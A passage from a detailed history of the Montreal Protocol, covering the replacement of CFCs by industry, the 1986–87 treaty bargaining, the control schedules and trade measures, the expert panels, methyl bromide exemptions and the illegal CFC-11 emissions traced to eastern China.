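The electronics industry changed fastest, though the chemical industry had expected it to be among the slowest. Manufacturers relied on CFC-113 to remove flux, which helps solder stick but leaves a residue that can damage the circuit board. Producers warned that CFC-113 would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, made the switch harder still by requiring suppliers to clean with CFCs.

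In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner derived from natural materials could remove flux from circuit boards. Other manufacturers turned to water-based cleaning, or changed the soldering process so the boards no longer needed washing. AT&T and the Canadian equipment maker Nortel were among the companies that investigated these methods and soon planned to stop using CFC-113. By 1991 some factories had cut their CFC use by 95%. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

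Falkner attributes the speed to the electronics industry's circumstances. The solvent accounted for a tiny part of the value of a computer or telephone exchange, and it did not end up in the product, so customers would not notice the change. Electronics firms also revised their production methods constantly and had no close ties to chemical suppliers. One environmental manager told researchers that "the writing was on the wall" and that the company preferred to move at its own pace.

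This fits badly with Stephen Andersen's memory of electronics firms rushing to find alternatives when the ozone hole appeared. According to Falkner, the industry argued after the treaty that CFCs were essential, and as late as January 1989 the newsletter *ENDS Report* ran the headline "Majority of electronics firms lack plans to replace CFCs". Andersen worked with the leading companies, so he may be remembering them rather than the average firm.

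DuPont had wanted to sell these customers a new solvent, and when they left, it lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. It did better in refrigeration, where manufacturers worked closely with their chemical suppliers and waited for them to develop a substitute. CFC use in cooling rose between 1985 and 1990. But the chemical producers did not control the whole refrigeration market. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German household refrigerator market.

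### Forecast and actual costs

Industry forecasts of the cost of controls varied widely. A 1983 study that Dugoua cites predicted that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000%. In September 1987 DuPont expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and to take another five to seven years, longer than it had estimated a year before. The Alliance estimated that a freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion between 1988 and 2000, which comes to about $80 million a year, or only about 30 cents per American each year.

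Development went faster than these forecasts. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 also fell faster than the company had planned.

Maxwell and Briscoe give no total cost for the move away from CFCs, but they report that expensive substitutes were not a serious obstacle. An example with invented figures shows why. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC, a substitute ten times as expensive adds $9 to the price, or less than 2%. Many electronics firms and spray makers avoided the new chemicals entirely, and forecasts of substitute prices could not reflect this.

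Existing equipment was the harder problem. Although refrigerant could be a small part of the price of a new car, doing without it in an old one could be expensive, and the United States had about 140 million cars whose air conditioners needed CFCs for servicing. In the early 1990s carmakers warned that supplies were about to run short. The government had to ask DuPont to keep producing CFCs for an extra year, which embarrassed both of them.

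Negotiators in 1986 and 1987 had none of these results. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes on substitutes, as Falkner points out, so they depended heavily on the chemical companies to tell them how quickly the world could stop using CFCs.

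## The 1986–1987 bargaining and the terms of the treaty

Experts from 25 countries met in Geneva in the first week of December 1986 to start writing the CFC protocol. By then, American producers had accepted some kind of international limit. Governments still disagreed about which chemicals to control, how to count them, and whether to require any cuts.

The United States made the boldest proposal. UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons Submitted by the US* (1986) sets out a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by cuts of 20, 50 and 95%. The dates were blank and the percentages were in brackets, which usually mark wording still open to negotiation. Before each cut, scientists would review the evidence and governments could change the next step. American negotiators called the numbers exploratory, partly because their own agencies had not agreed on how deep the cuts should be or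 how fast to make them. But according to Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019), Congress and environmental groups took the numbers as a firm commitment.

The European Community offered much less. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records the Community's suggestion that existing producers limit their output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly to 1986 levels, while governments studied whether to do more. One delegate warned that freezing production would give the current producers a monopoly.

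Canada wanted to cap world emissions and divide the total among countries, 75% by national income and 25% by population. A country with 10% of the world's people and 1% of its income would get 3.25% of the total (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1). An expert from a developing country called this discriminatory. Canada replied that the formula would be hardest on the big producers. Both claims could be true, since poor countries used very few CFCs.

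Delegates also argued about whether they could discuss halons, because UNEP's governing council had told them to write a protocol on CFCs. They split evenly. Figures that a scientific subgroup produced the following April supported including halons. The world made about 20 million kilograms a year of the two main halons and 160 million of CFC-113. Weighted by ozone-depleting potential, the halons came to 130 million and the CFC-113 to 128 million, so the halons threatened ozone about as much despite their much smaller quantity.

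### How a 20% cut became 50%

UNEP reports that at the second session, in Vienna in February 1987, the Community now supported an early freeze on production and a total ban on imports from countries outside the treaty. The Community also accepted that some reduction might be a desirable precaution, if industry had time to adjust. The American delegate was still impatient, and pointed out that another quarter of a million tons of CFCs had entered the air since December. He compared the treaty to a bridge, since engineers build in safeguards without first proving that a bridge will collapse.

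The Community's internal rules probably helped it to keep changing its position. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* explains that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' council drafted the Community's positions, and that each chair served six months. Britain had held the chair in late 1986, so by July 1987 it had left the committee, and Belgium, Denmark and West Germany were drafting the position. Britain could still block their draft, because the full membership decided by consensus.

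At the April session in Geneva, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, proposed a freeze by 1990 and then cuts of 20 percentage points every two years, reaching zero in 2000. The Community would accept a freeze and one automatic cut of 20%, followed by reviews every four years. It argued that going further would be pointless if important producers refused to sign. Switzerland wanted a 50% cut within five years.

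Tolba met separately with a small group of delegation heads and wrote a compromise text. UNEP reports that by the end of the week they had agreed on the freeze and the 20% cut. They had not agreed on a further 30% cut, for which Tolba's text gave two options. In one, the cut would happen after six years if a majority of members voted for it. In the other, it would happen after eight years unless two-thirds voted to stop it.

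Both versions left the decision until later, when the science would be better. Under the first, the cut needed a majority to take effect, so a government that opposed it only had to prevent one. Under the second, the cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voted to cancel it. The final treaty used the second approach and made the cut harder to cancel, because the two-thirds also had to account for two-thirds of the members' CFC consumption. Added to the 20% already agreed, this cut brought the treaty's total reduction to 50%.

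### Production or consumption

The longest technical argument was over what the limits should count. The Community wanted to control production alone. Its negotiators argued that a chemical must be made before it can be emitted, that scarcity would push every user towards substitutes, and that production limits were the easiest to enforce.

Most other delegations suspected a commercial motive. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, negotiated the article on controls. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records American diplomats' memories, he says Europe exported about 40% of its production. At that rate, if Europe made 100 tonnes, it would use 60 at home and export 40. If it then had to halve production, it could stop exporting and keep the remaining 50 tonnes. European users would lose only 17% of their supply, while foreign customers would lose all of theirs.

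Reinstein recalls settling this over dinner with a friend from the European Commission. They decided that the treaty would have to control both production and consumption. Both had instructions to hold firm, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it and then pretended to find the idea interesting. Reinstein was recalling this long afterwards and gets some dates wrong, but UNEP's record of the April session includes a revised formula, based on Swedish and Community proposals, that limits both production and consumption. By his account, the Europeans accepted the compromise fairly easily, but EPA held out until the final week in Montreal, when he pushed it through over the agency's objections.

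The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 40 consumes 70. The definition covers only bulk chemicals, not those already inside a product, so the CFCs in an imported refrigerator count toward the consumption of the country that filled it.

### The dispute in Washington

In November 1986 the American position had the approval of the State Department, EPA, the Commerce and Energy departments and the White House budget office, among others. In early 1987, as an agreement began to look likely, opposition grew among officials in the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments, the White House science office and the president's staff. They argued their case in the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level body that advised President Reagan.

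Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, objected that many producing countries might stay out and that all countries should bear the same burden. He also doubted that substitutes would be safe and affordable, and wanted to wait until scientists agreed. His worry about participation was reasonable, because modellers at Würzburg had just shown that a few holdouts could undo much of the benefit of a deep cut. But waiting for scientists to agree fully would have meant missing the 1987 deadline and letting chlorine build up.

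The suggestion that people could simply wear hats and sunglasses also came from this camp, though Benedick did not say who made it when he told the Senate about it. Newspapers at the time attributed it to Hodel, who disputed their reports. The measure would not have protected crops. According to Benedick, the same opponents also tried to have him removed from his job.

Congress pushed the other way. Two Senate bills of 1987 proposed American controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, and members of Congress were drafting trade restrictions against countries that would not share the burden. Foreign governments therefore had to consider what the United States might do if the talks failed. At a hearing in May, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether his bills had helped in the negotiations. Benedick said they had, though he was unlikely to tell a senator otherwise. In June the Senate voted 80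 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to keep to the original American position.

Economists inside the administration also supported controls. The president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the cost of restricting CFCs with the value of preventing skin-cancer deaths, and found that the benefits were much larger. Militello says that the analysis strengthened support for the treaty. The figures people usually quote come from a fuller study, which EPA published in 1988 to justify its domestic rules. It gives the following values for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

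| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same controls in the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, including among people born as late as 2074. EPA valued each death avoided at $3 million and assumed that CFC use would otherwise keep growing for decades. It discounted future benefits by only 2% a year. At that rate, a dollar of benefit a century away counts as 14 cents today, compared with about a third of a cent at 6%. A higher rate would therefore have removed much of the benefit, but EPA estimated benefits at 170 times the costs, so they could have fallen a great deal and still exceeded the costs.

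On these numbers, the United States was large enough to escape the free-rider problem. It would have gained even by acting alone, though it would have forgone more than 60% of the benefit. Sunstein argues that, in general, no nation could achieve much against ozone depletion on its own, especially in the long run. EPA's study came too late to influence the negotiators, but the Council's analysis had already supported the same conclusion.

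By June the remaining disagreement was mainly over the second step, an extra 30% cut. Only the State Department and EPA wanted it to take effect unless members voted to stop it. They argued that companies could meet a 20% cut through recycling and conservation with existing technology, but that a 50% cut would give them a reason to develop substitutes.

Reagan sided with the State Department. Militello gives much of the credit to George Shultz, the Secretary of State, who had great influence with Reagan. Shultz's department warned that the United States would lose credibility if it abandoned a treaty it had promoted, and that EPA would then have to regulate American companies alone. It also pointed to support from both parties in Congress. Militello thinks the approaching 1988 election also played a part, but adds that the press barely covered the decision, so it was unlikely to win many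 votes.

Officials had drafted the American position months before the public reaction to the hats and sunglasses, when few voters were following the negotiations. That reaction still seems to have affected the outcome. Public attention and Congress had a smaller role than the officials who drafted the position, though perhaps a necessary one, because they made it hard to abandon.

### The schedule and the weighted basket

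The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original treaty, which controls five CFCs and three halons. The table shows the limits on CFCs in developed countries as a percentage of each country's 1986 level.

| From | Consumption | Production |
|---|---:|---:|
| July 1989 | 100 | 110 |
| July 1993 | 80 | 90 |
| July 1998 | 50 | 65 |

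Countries could use the extra production only to supply developing countries' basic needs or to concentrate output in fewer factories. Reinstein explains that chemical plants do not run well much below 70% of capacity, so companies would rather close one plant and keep another well used than run both at half capacity. With the extra production, a country could still make up to 65% of its 1986 output after the 50% cut. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, starting in 1992. Reinstein remembers that the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to protect their military uses, such as extinguishing fires in aircraft.

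Negotiators chose 1986 as the base year partly because a future year would have let companies raise output beforehand to earn a larger allowance. They made one exception, for factories that a country had already started or contracted for and had written into national law before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, which had new plants in its five-year plan.

The limits apply to a weighted total for all five CFCs, so each government can choose where to make its cuts. CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. Take a country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its weighted total is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140, and it must reach 70. It could do so in any of these ways:

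| Choice | CFC-11 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Halve both | 50 | 25 | 70 |
| Protect the solvent | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Give up the solvent | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Give up CFC-11 | 0 | 87.5 | 70 |

In the last case the country uses 75% more CFC-113 than before and still complies. A government with a large electronics industry could keep using CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent and cut CFCs in foams or spray cans, where replacements were easier to find. The ozone layer gets much the same protection either way, provided the weights are right. Halons are in a separate basket, so a country cannot trade them against CFCs. The halon weights were the least certain, and the treaty allows members to revise the weights after a scientific review.

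### Developing countries

Few developing countries took part in the talks, though Reinstein goes too far in saying they were basically absent. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela all sent experts to at least one session, and Essam Hawas of Egypt led the groups on trade and on developing countries. Benedick remembers an Indian diplomat telling him early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In April, Ghana's delegate complained that so few developing countries were taking part, and Colombia's would accept the session's report only with reservations, because nobody had translated the working papers into Spanish.

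Argentina argued that industrial countries caused more than 80% of the pollution and should bear the burden. The April draft exempted countries that used less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms of CFCs per person, for five or ten years. The final terms were more generous. Article 5 let a developing country using less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay each step by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level.

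The treaty capped developing countries' annual use at 0.3 weighted kilograms per person, although the Los Angeles Times reported at the signing that it placed no limits on the Third World. The cap was high enough that a country of 100 million people using 5,000 weighted tonnes a year could increase its consumption sixfold, to 30,000. A country would measure its later cuts from its average use in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. This brought back the problem that the 1986 base year had solved, since a country that used more in the mid-1990s would get a larger allowance afterwards.

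Richer members also promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and to help with subsidies, credits and loan guarantees, but the treaty named no sums and created no fund.

### Taking effect and changing course

The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if the Vienna Convention was in force and at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified the treaty. A week before the signing, the United States asked for a much higher threshold. Under the existing draft, countries responsible for 40% of world production could have kept the treaty from taking effect. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reports that the American proposal would have let any single country with 10% of production do so, including Japan or the Soviet Union.

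American allies and environmental groups objected. The demand resembles a tactic Militello describes, in which opponents within the administration set conditions that other countries could not meet. But it also had a legitimate purpose. A high threshold protects countries that ratify early from having to start cutting while their competitors wait. The two-thirds rule gave some of this protection without letting Japan or the Soviet Union block the treaty alone.

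Under Article 6, members must assess the controls starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The panels report their conclusions to the members, who decide how to respond.

Members can then tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, provided they represent at least half of the members' consumption. About six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

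The voting rules also made it easier to strengthen the treaty than to weaken it. Adopting deeper cuts required the support of countries accounting for half of total consumption, while cancelling the 1998 cut required countries accounting for two-thirds. In most treaties, a government that opposes a change can refuse to ratify it. Under this one, it had to either persuade other members to vote with it or withdraw from the treaty, which it could not do immediately.

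### Why trade measures could make joining worthwhile

Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from countries outside it. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Other members could still do so, but could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 40 to a non-member would then have to count all 100 as consumption.

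Reinstein had wanted to cover two further kinds of trade: products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and products made with them, such as electronics. Negotiators settled the details with Finland, which spoke for the Nordic countries, at a lunchtime meeting in Montreal. Members would list products containing the chemicals and then ban their import, but any member that objected to the list would be exempt. For products made with CFCs, members promised only to study whether a ban was feasible.

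World trade rules generally forbid such discrimination but make an exception for measures that protect human, animal or plant life. A legal expert from GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, told negotiators that the article could qualify, but warned that covering more goods would make a challenge more likely. To keep the treatment fair, the negotiators let members exempt a non-member that was meeting the same limits. Reinstein remembers this applying only to Colombia.

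The economist Scott Barrett thinks these measures changed the free-rider problem. His argument can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there are twenty similar countries, each of which loses 5 overall by making its own cut. Members stop trading certain goods with outsiders, and this trade is worth 1 to a country for each partner. A country that joins can then trade these goods only with other members, while one that stays out can trade them only with other outsiders. If k of the other nineteen have joined, a country's gain from joining is −5 + k − (19 − k), or 2k − 24.

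| Others already in | Gain from joining, no trade measures | Gain from joining, with trade measures |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −5 | −24 |
| 6 | −5 | −12 |
| 12 | −5 | 0 |
| 15 | −5 | 6 |
| 19 | −5 | 14 |

Without trade measures, a country is always better off staying out of the treaty, but with them, its best choice depends on how many others have joined. Below 12 members, it is still better off outside. Below 10, joining is even less attractive than it would be without trade measures, because it cuts the country off from most of its trading partners. Above 12, the country is better off joining, and staying out becomes worse with each new member. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point that all but forced countries to join.

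Getting more than 12 countries to ratify is difficult because none wants to be among the first. The entry-into-force rule helps. If the treaty takes effect only once 13 countries have ratified it, a country can ratify early without making cuts or losing trade until enough others have ratified too.

The threat also has to be believable, because members lose trade when they carry it out. In the example, two members would each lose 18 by shutting out the other eighteen countries, but nineteen members would each lose only 1 by shutting out the last. Manufacturers may even welcome the restrictions. Early CFC-free refrigerators were likely to cost more, and Reinstein feared that a country such as South Korea could stay out of the treaty and take over the American market with cheaper refrigerators that used CFCs. However, Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*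 that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

According to Reinstein, members never had to impose the restrictions. We would expect this if the threat worked, but also if countries joined for other reasons. The threat was weaker in 1987 than many later accounts suggest, because the ban on products containing CFCs was still only a plan. At first, the restrictions would have done little harm to a country that made CFCs for its own use and exported few goods containing them.

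### How many countries agreed in 1987

The dated signatures in the treaty record show that 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That is fewer than the 46 nations reported in a *Los Angeles Times* headline at the time as having agreed on the pact, and far fewer than the common claim that every country in the world agreed to it that year. The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan, along with a few developing countries such as Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Mexico. The Soviet Union signed that December, and Australia the following June.

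When the period for signing closed in September 1988, 45 states and the European Community had signed, but China, India, Brazil and South Korea had not. A signature only shows that a government intends to join, and most governments must then ratify the treaty before it binds them. The United States ratified it in April 1988 and the Community on 16 December, sixteen days before it took effect. Ratification became universal only in September 2009, when East Timor joined, 22 years after the Montreal conference.

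## Tightening the treaty after 1987, with and without public alarm

UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), a summary of the first expert reviews under the treaty, forecast that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double during the next century even if every country joined the 1987 treaty and complied with it. By the time UNEP circulated the report, many governments had already promised to give up CFCs altogether, less than two years after arguing over a 50% cut.

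In those two years, new measurements, headlines and company announcements came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. But members kept revising the treaty for decades after most newspapers lost interest in it, so we can compare the years of public alarm with the later ones.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

In late 1986 NASA and several partners, including NOAA, WMO and UNEP, asked a group of scientists to resolve a discrepancy in ozone measurements. Readings from a NASA satellite suggested that ozone was falling quickly worldwide, while Dobson instruments on the ground showed much less change. More than 100 scientists eventually contributed to the group, called the Ozone Trends Panel and led by Robert Watson of NASA.

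Much of the trend in the satellite's readings turned out to be false. The satellite compared ultraviolet light reflected from the Earth with sunlight that a metal plate reflected into its sensor. The plate had darkened in space, which made the readings drift. Nobody could say exactly how much it had darkened, so the panel corrected the readings against the ground stations.

The ground records had faults too. Operators had sometimes recalibrated their instruments without correcting older figures, which left sudden jumps in the data. The panel removed the jumps where it could, then statistically subtracted known natural influences such as the solar cycle. It also estimated a separate trend for each month, as Sherwood Rowland and his student Neil Harris had begun to do. Ozone varies most from year to year in winter, and a method that assumes the same trend in every month can hide a loss that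 happens mainly in winter.

The panel announced its results on 15 March 1988. From 1969 to 1986, average ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 30 and 64° north, a belt that includes most of the United States, Europe and Japan. Winter losses were 2.3 to 6.2%, depending on latitude. UNEP's 1989 summary, which used two more years of data, gives a winter loss of 3 to 5%. The large 1986 assessment had found no significant worldwide trend.

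The panel was more confident about the cause of ozone loss in the south than in the north, where most voters lived. From the 1987 expedition, it concluded that the evidence over Antarctica pointed strongly to man-made chlorine. In the north, it had ruled out the natural causes it knew about, but would say only that CFCs might explain some or all of the loss.

Nine days later, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Governments took about a year to make similar commitments. In March 1989 the European Community's environment ministers agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush backed the same goal the next day. In May, governments meeting in Helsinki issued a declaration with the same deadline.

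Britain's change was the most striking, because it had resisted strict controls throughout the original negotiations. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister and a chemist by training, now hosted an international conference on saving the ozone layer. Her government's scientific advisers had concluded in 1988 that the world needed cuts of at least 85%. ICI had stopped resisting, and Green parties were gaining votes across Western Europe. All of these influences pushed Britain toward stricter controls, so we can't tell from its change of position which mattered most.

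### How a 1989 finding became a 1990 decision

Governments convened the treaty's experts before it took effect. In October 1988 a working group in The Hague set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. According to UNEP's summary, 136 scientists from 25 countries wrote or reviewed the scientific report, and 110 experts from 22 countries wrote the one on technology.

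The scientific panel's figures implied that the ozone hole would not close until atmospheric chlorine fell by at least a third, which the 1987 cuts could not achieve. UNEP listed a complete phase-out of CFCs and halons as one of the few ways to achieve that reduction, but only if members also phased out carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, which the 1987 treaty did not control.

Few people outside industry had heard of methyl chloroform, a solvent used mostly for cleaning metal, but ending its use was one of the quickest ways to reduce chlorine in the atmosphere. It does about a tenth as much harm to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11, but factories used a great deal of it. It stays in the air for only about five years on average, so about 86% of it is gone ten years after emissions stop, compared with 17% of CFC-11.

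UNEP's summary compared the existing treaty with four kinds of phase-out, which differed in how they treated the two extra chemicals and how many HCFCs would replace CFCs. The technology panel thought developed and developing countries together could cut the five main CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000. It also thought a near-complete phase-out of methyl chloroform was feasible by then.

UNEP circulated the draft at the end of July 1989. Four weeks later a working group met in Nairobi to merge the panels' reports and recommend amendments. Members adopted the revisions in London in June 1990. The table shows when developed countries had to end production, or the limit that applied if there was no end date.

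| Substance | Montreal, 1987 | London, June 1990 | Copenhagen, November 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 50% cut by 1998 | 2000 | 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | 2000 | 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | 2000 | 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | 2005 | 1996 |
| HCFCs | No limit | No limit | 2030 |
| Methyl bromide | No limit | No limit | Freeze from 1995 |

The panels had less influence on the CFC date than this sequence suggests, because governments had already chosen 2000 before UNEP circulated the summary. The experts reassured governments that they could meet that date. Methyl chloroform is better evidence of expert influence, because nobody had organised a boycott of it and the argument for controlling it came almost entirely from calculations about chlorine.

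Alarm played a larger part in the decisions made at the 1992 Copenhagen meeting. On 3 February 1992 NASA announced that aircraft had found record levels of chlorine monoxide over New England and eastern Canada, and warned that an ozone hole might form over the Arctic. Three days later the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and on 11 February President Bush brought the American CFC deadline forward to the end of 1995. The hole did not appear that spring because the Arctic air warmed early, but the treaty's members still adopted the same deadline at Copenhagen in November.

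They also had other reasons. New assessments had found ozone losses in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun, and companies were replacing CFCs faster than expected. The false alarm probably affected the date, but it could do so only because substitutes were nearly ready.

### Who sits on the panels

The technology and economics panels merged after 1990, leaving three panels. According to UNEP, the scientific panel's co-chairs recruit authors, several outside reviewers read each chapter, and the scientists then meet for a week to agree on the conclusions. Governments can ask the panel questions, but they do not approve the summary line by line, as they do for the UN's climate panel.

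For the 2026 report, NOAA's timetable set the outside review for late April and required every cited paper to be accepted by a journal by 1 June. The summary was finished at a meeting in Geneva in July. This schedule leaves little room for late findings, but it means other scientists have reviewed the evidence before it reaches delegates.

The technology panel relies heavily on industry. Its committees on refrigeration, foams, solvents and other uses include employees of companies that make or use the chemicals. A foam factory's engineer can judge more easily than an academic whether the factory could run on a different gas, but may have reasons to exaggerate the difficulty of switching.

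Edward Parson regards these committees as one of the treaty's main strengths. They bring together people with competing interests. If a CFC-113 producer said that nobody could replace the solvent, an electronics engineer who was already replacing it might be there to disagree. In 1989 the panel predicted that changes in products and manufacturing would replace about 60% of CFC use, with HCFCs and HFCs taking at most 40%. Companies building HCFC factories had reason to predict a larger share for HCFCs.

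Formal rules also address conflicts of interest. Experts serve as individuals and may not take instructions from employers or governments. Guidelines that members adopted in 2012 require experts to disclose relevant interests and to withdraw from some discussions when those interests conflict with their work. These rules help when one expert has a conflict, but are less useful if almost everyone who knows a subject depends on the same industry.

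Government experts have interests too. In 1989 Stephen Andersen of the EPA co-chaired both the technology and economics panels and chaired the solvents committee. This probably helped the panels work quickly, but it also gave one official, whose government wanted a phase-out, a great deal of influence over what members heard about whether it was feasible.

The experts were sometimes too cautious. In 1989 the technology panel warned that cutting halons by more than 60 to 80% might force a choice between harming the ozone layer and accepting more fires. Three years later members agreed to end halon production in 1994. Users coped mainly by recycling existing stocks and no longer releasing halons in tests and training. Aircraft still depend on those stocks, and delegates were discussing them again in July 2026.

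### Money for developing countries

China and India, with about two billion people between them, had not joined the treaty by 1989, and both expected to build many more refrigerators. At the 0.3 kilograms per person that the treaty allowed developing countries, they could have used 600,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, roughly half of world use in 1986.

Both wanted money before they would commit. In London, members created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing countries' "incremental" costs, the extra expense of complying with the treaty. In an invented example, a refrigerator factory needs a $1 million production line that works without CFCs, but would have spent $600,000 on a new line anyway. The fund would pay the other $400,000.

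American officials opposed the fund in early 1990, partly because they feared that developing countries would demand the same for climate change. They gave way shortly before the London meeting, after criticism from allies, Congress and American companies. Donors offered $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from developing countries runs the fund, so donors cannot control it alone.

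The experts could estimate the cost of conversion, but political leaders had to agree to pay it through the fund. This was a new kind of expense, and the attention ozone was receiving in 1990 made it embarrassing to refuse.

### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

By the mid-1990s the public mostly thought the ozone problem was solved. Methyl bromide was one of the main ozone-depleting substances left. Farmers inject the gas into soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, because it kills fungi, worms and weeds at once. Some of it escapes into the air and carries bromine to the stratosphere.

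In 1997 members agreed that developed countries would stop most uses of methyl bromide by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. They allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, where farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption. The second condition is hard to define, because almost anyone who has to give up a useful chemical suffers some disruption, not only growers who lose sales to competitors.

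California's strawberry growers and Florida's tomato growers argued that alternatives to methyl bromide gave smaller or less reliable harvests. They also pointed out that Mexican competitors could use the chemical for ten years longer. In 1998 Congress delayed the American phase-out from 2001 to 2005, the date the treaty set. At a special meeting in March 2004, member countries granted the United States an exemption for 2005 equal to about 35% of its 1991 consumption.

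The methyl bromide committee examined every request and sometimes recommended less than a country wanted. But it had to judge what farmers could afford, and the farmers supplied much of the information for that judgment. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that members put protecting a profitable industry ahead of the caution that had guided the early treaty.

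No single product did everything that methyl bromide did, so chemical companies had less to gain from replacing it than from replacing CFCs. The closest replacement was methyl iodide, which EPA approved in 2007. Farmworkers and environmental groups in California campaigned against methyl iodide because it is highly toxic, and the manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 2012. Public attention therefore helped to defeat a substitute at a time when very few people were paying attention to methyl bromide itself.

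American exemptions for methyl bromide shrank each year, and the last one for strawberry fields covered 2016. The delay did less lasting damage than a similar delay for CFCs would have, because methyl bromide stays in the air for less than a year on average. Members have never phased out its use to treat traded goods for pests, but they have largely ended its other uses, and in November 2026 they cut the methyl bromide committee's regular reporting to once every two years.

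### The missing CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. By then countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production.

Montzka's team used the amount of CFC-11 in the air, its rate of decline and its lifetime to calculate that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. A change in atmospheric circulation could have caused part of the slowdown in the decline, so they looked for other evidence. The difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Air reaching Hawaii also carried CFC-11 together with other industrial gases, which suggested that the source was in East Asia.

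A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source with measurements from South Korea and Japan. When the wind brought unusually high levels of CFC-11, they used weather models to trace where the air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest because much of the world was too far from any suitable station.

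The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, had already found a likely use in 2018, when people at 18 Chinese foam companies confirmed that their companies used CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative and made good foam. The Chinese government disputed how widespread the practice was, but it inspected factories, closed some illegal production and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 world emissions of CFC-11 had fallen most of the way back to their level before the rise.

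Chemists brought this about without a new treaty obligation, because China had already agreed to stop making CFC-11 for such uses. The case got some press coverage, including a *New York Times* investigation, and embarrassment may have encouraged Beijing to act quickly. But there was nothing like the public alarm of 1988. The other members learned from the monitoring that somebody was breaking the rules, and later where to look.

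Detecting the unexpected CFC-11 emissions depended partly on where the monitoring stations happened to be. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2019) estimates that ten years of unexpected CFC-11 production for foam would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by a few years, because foam keeps leaking the gas long after it is made. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed recovery by well over a decade. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) warned in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that unexpected emissions of carbon tetrachloride and HFCs were also weakening the treaty.

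### The Kigali Amendment

Companies had adopted HFCs to comply with the treaty, and the objection to them was their effect on the climate. In 2009 Guus Velders, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, and colleagues estimated that without new rules, HFC emissions in 2050 could have 9 to 19% of the warming effect of that year's projected carbon dioxide emissions.

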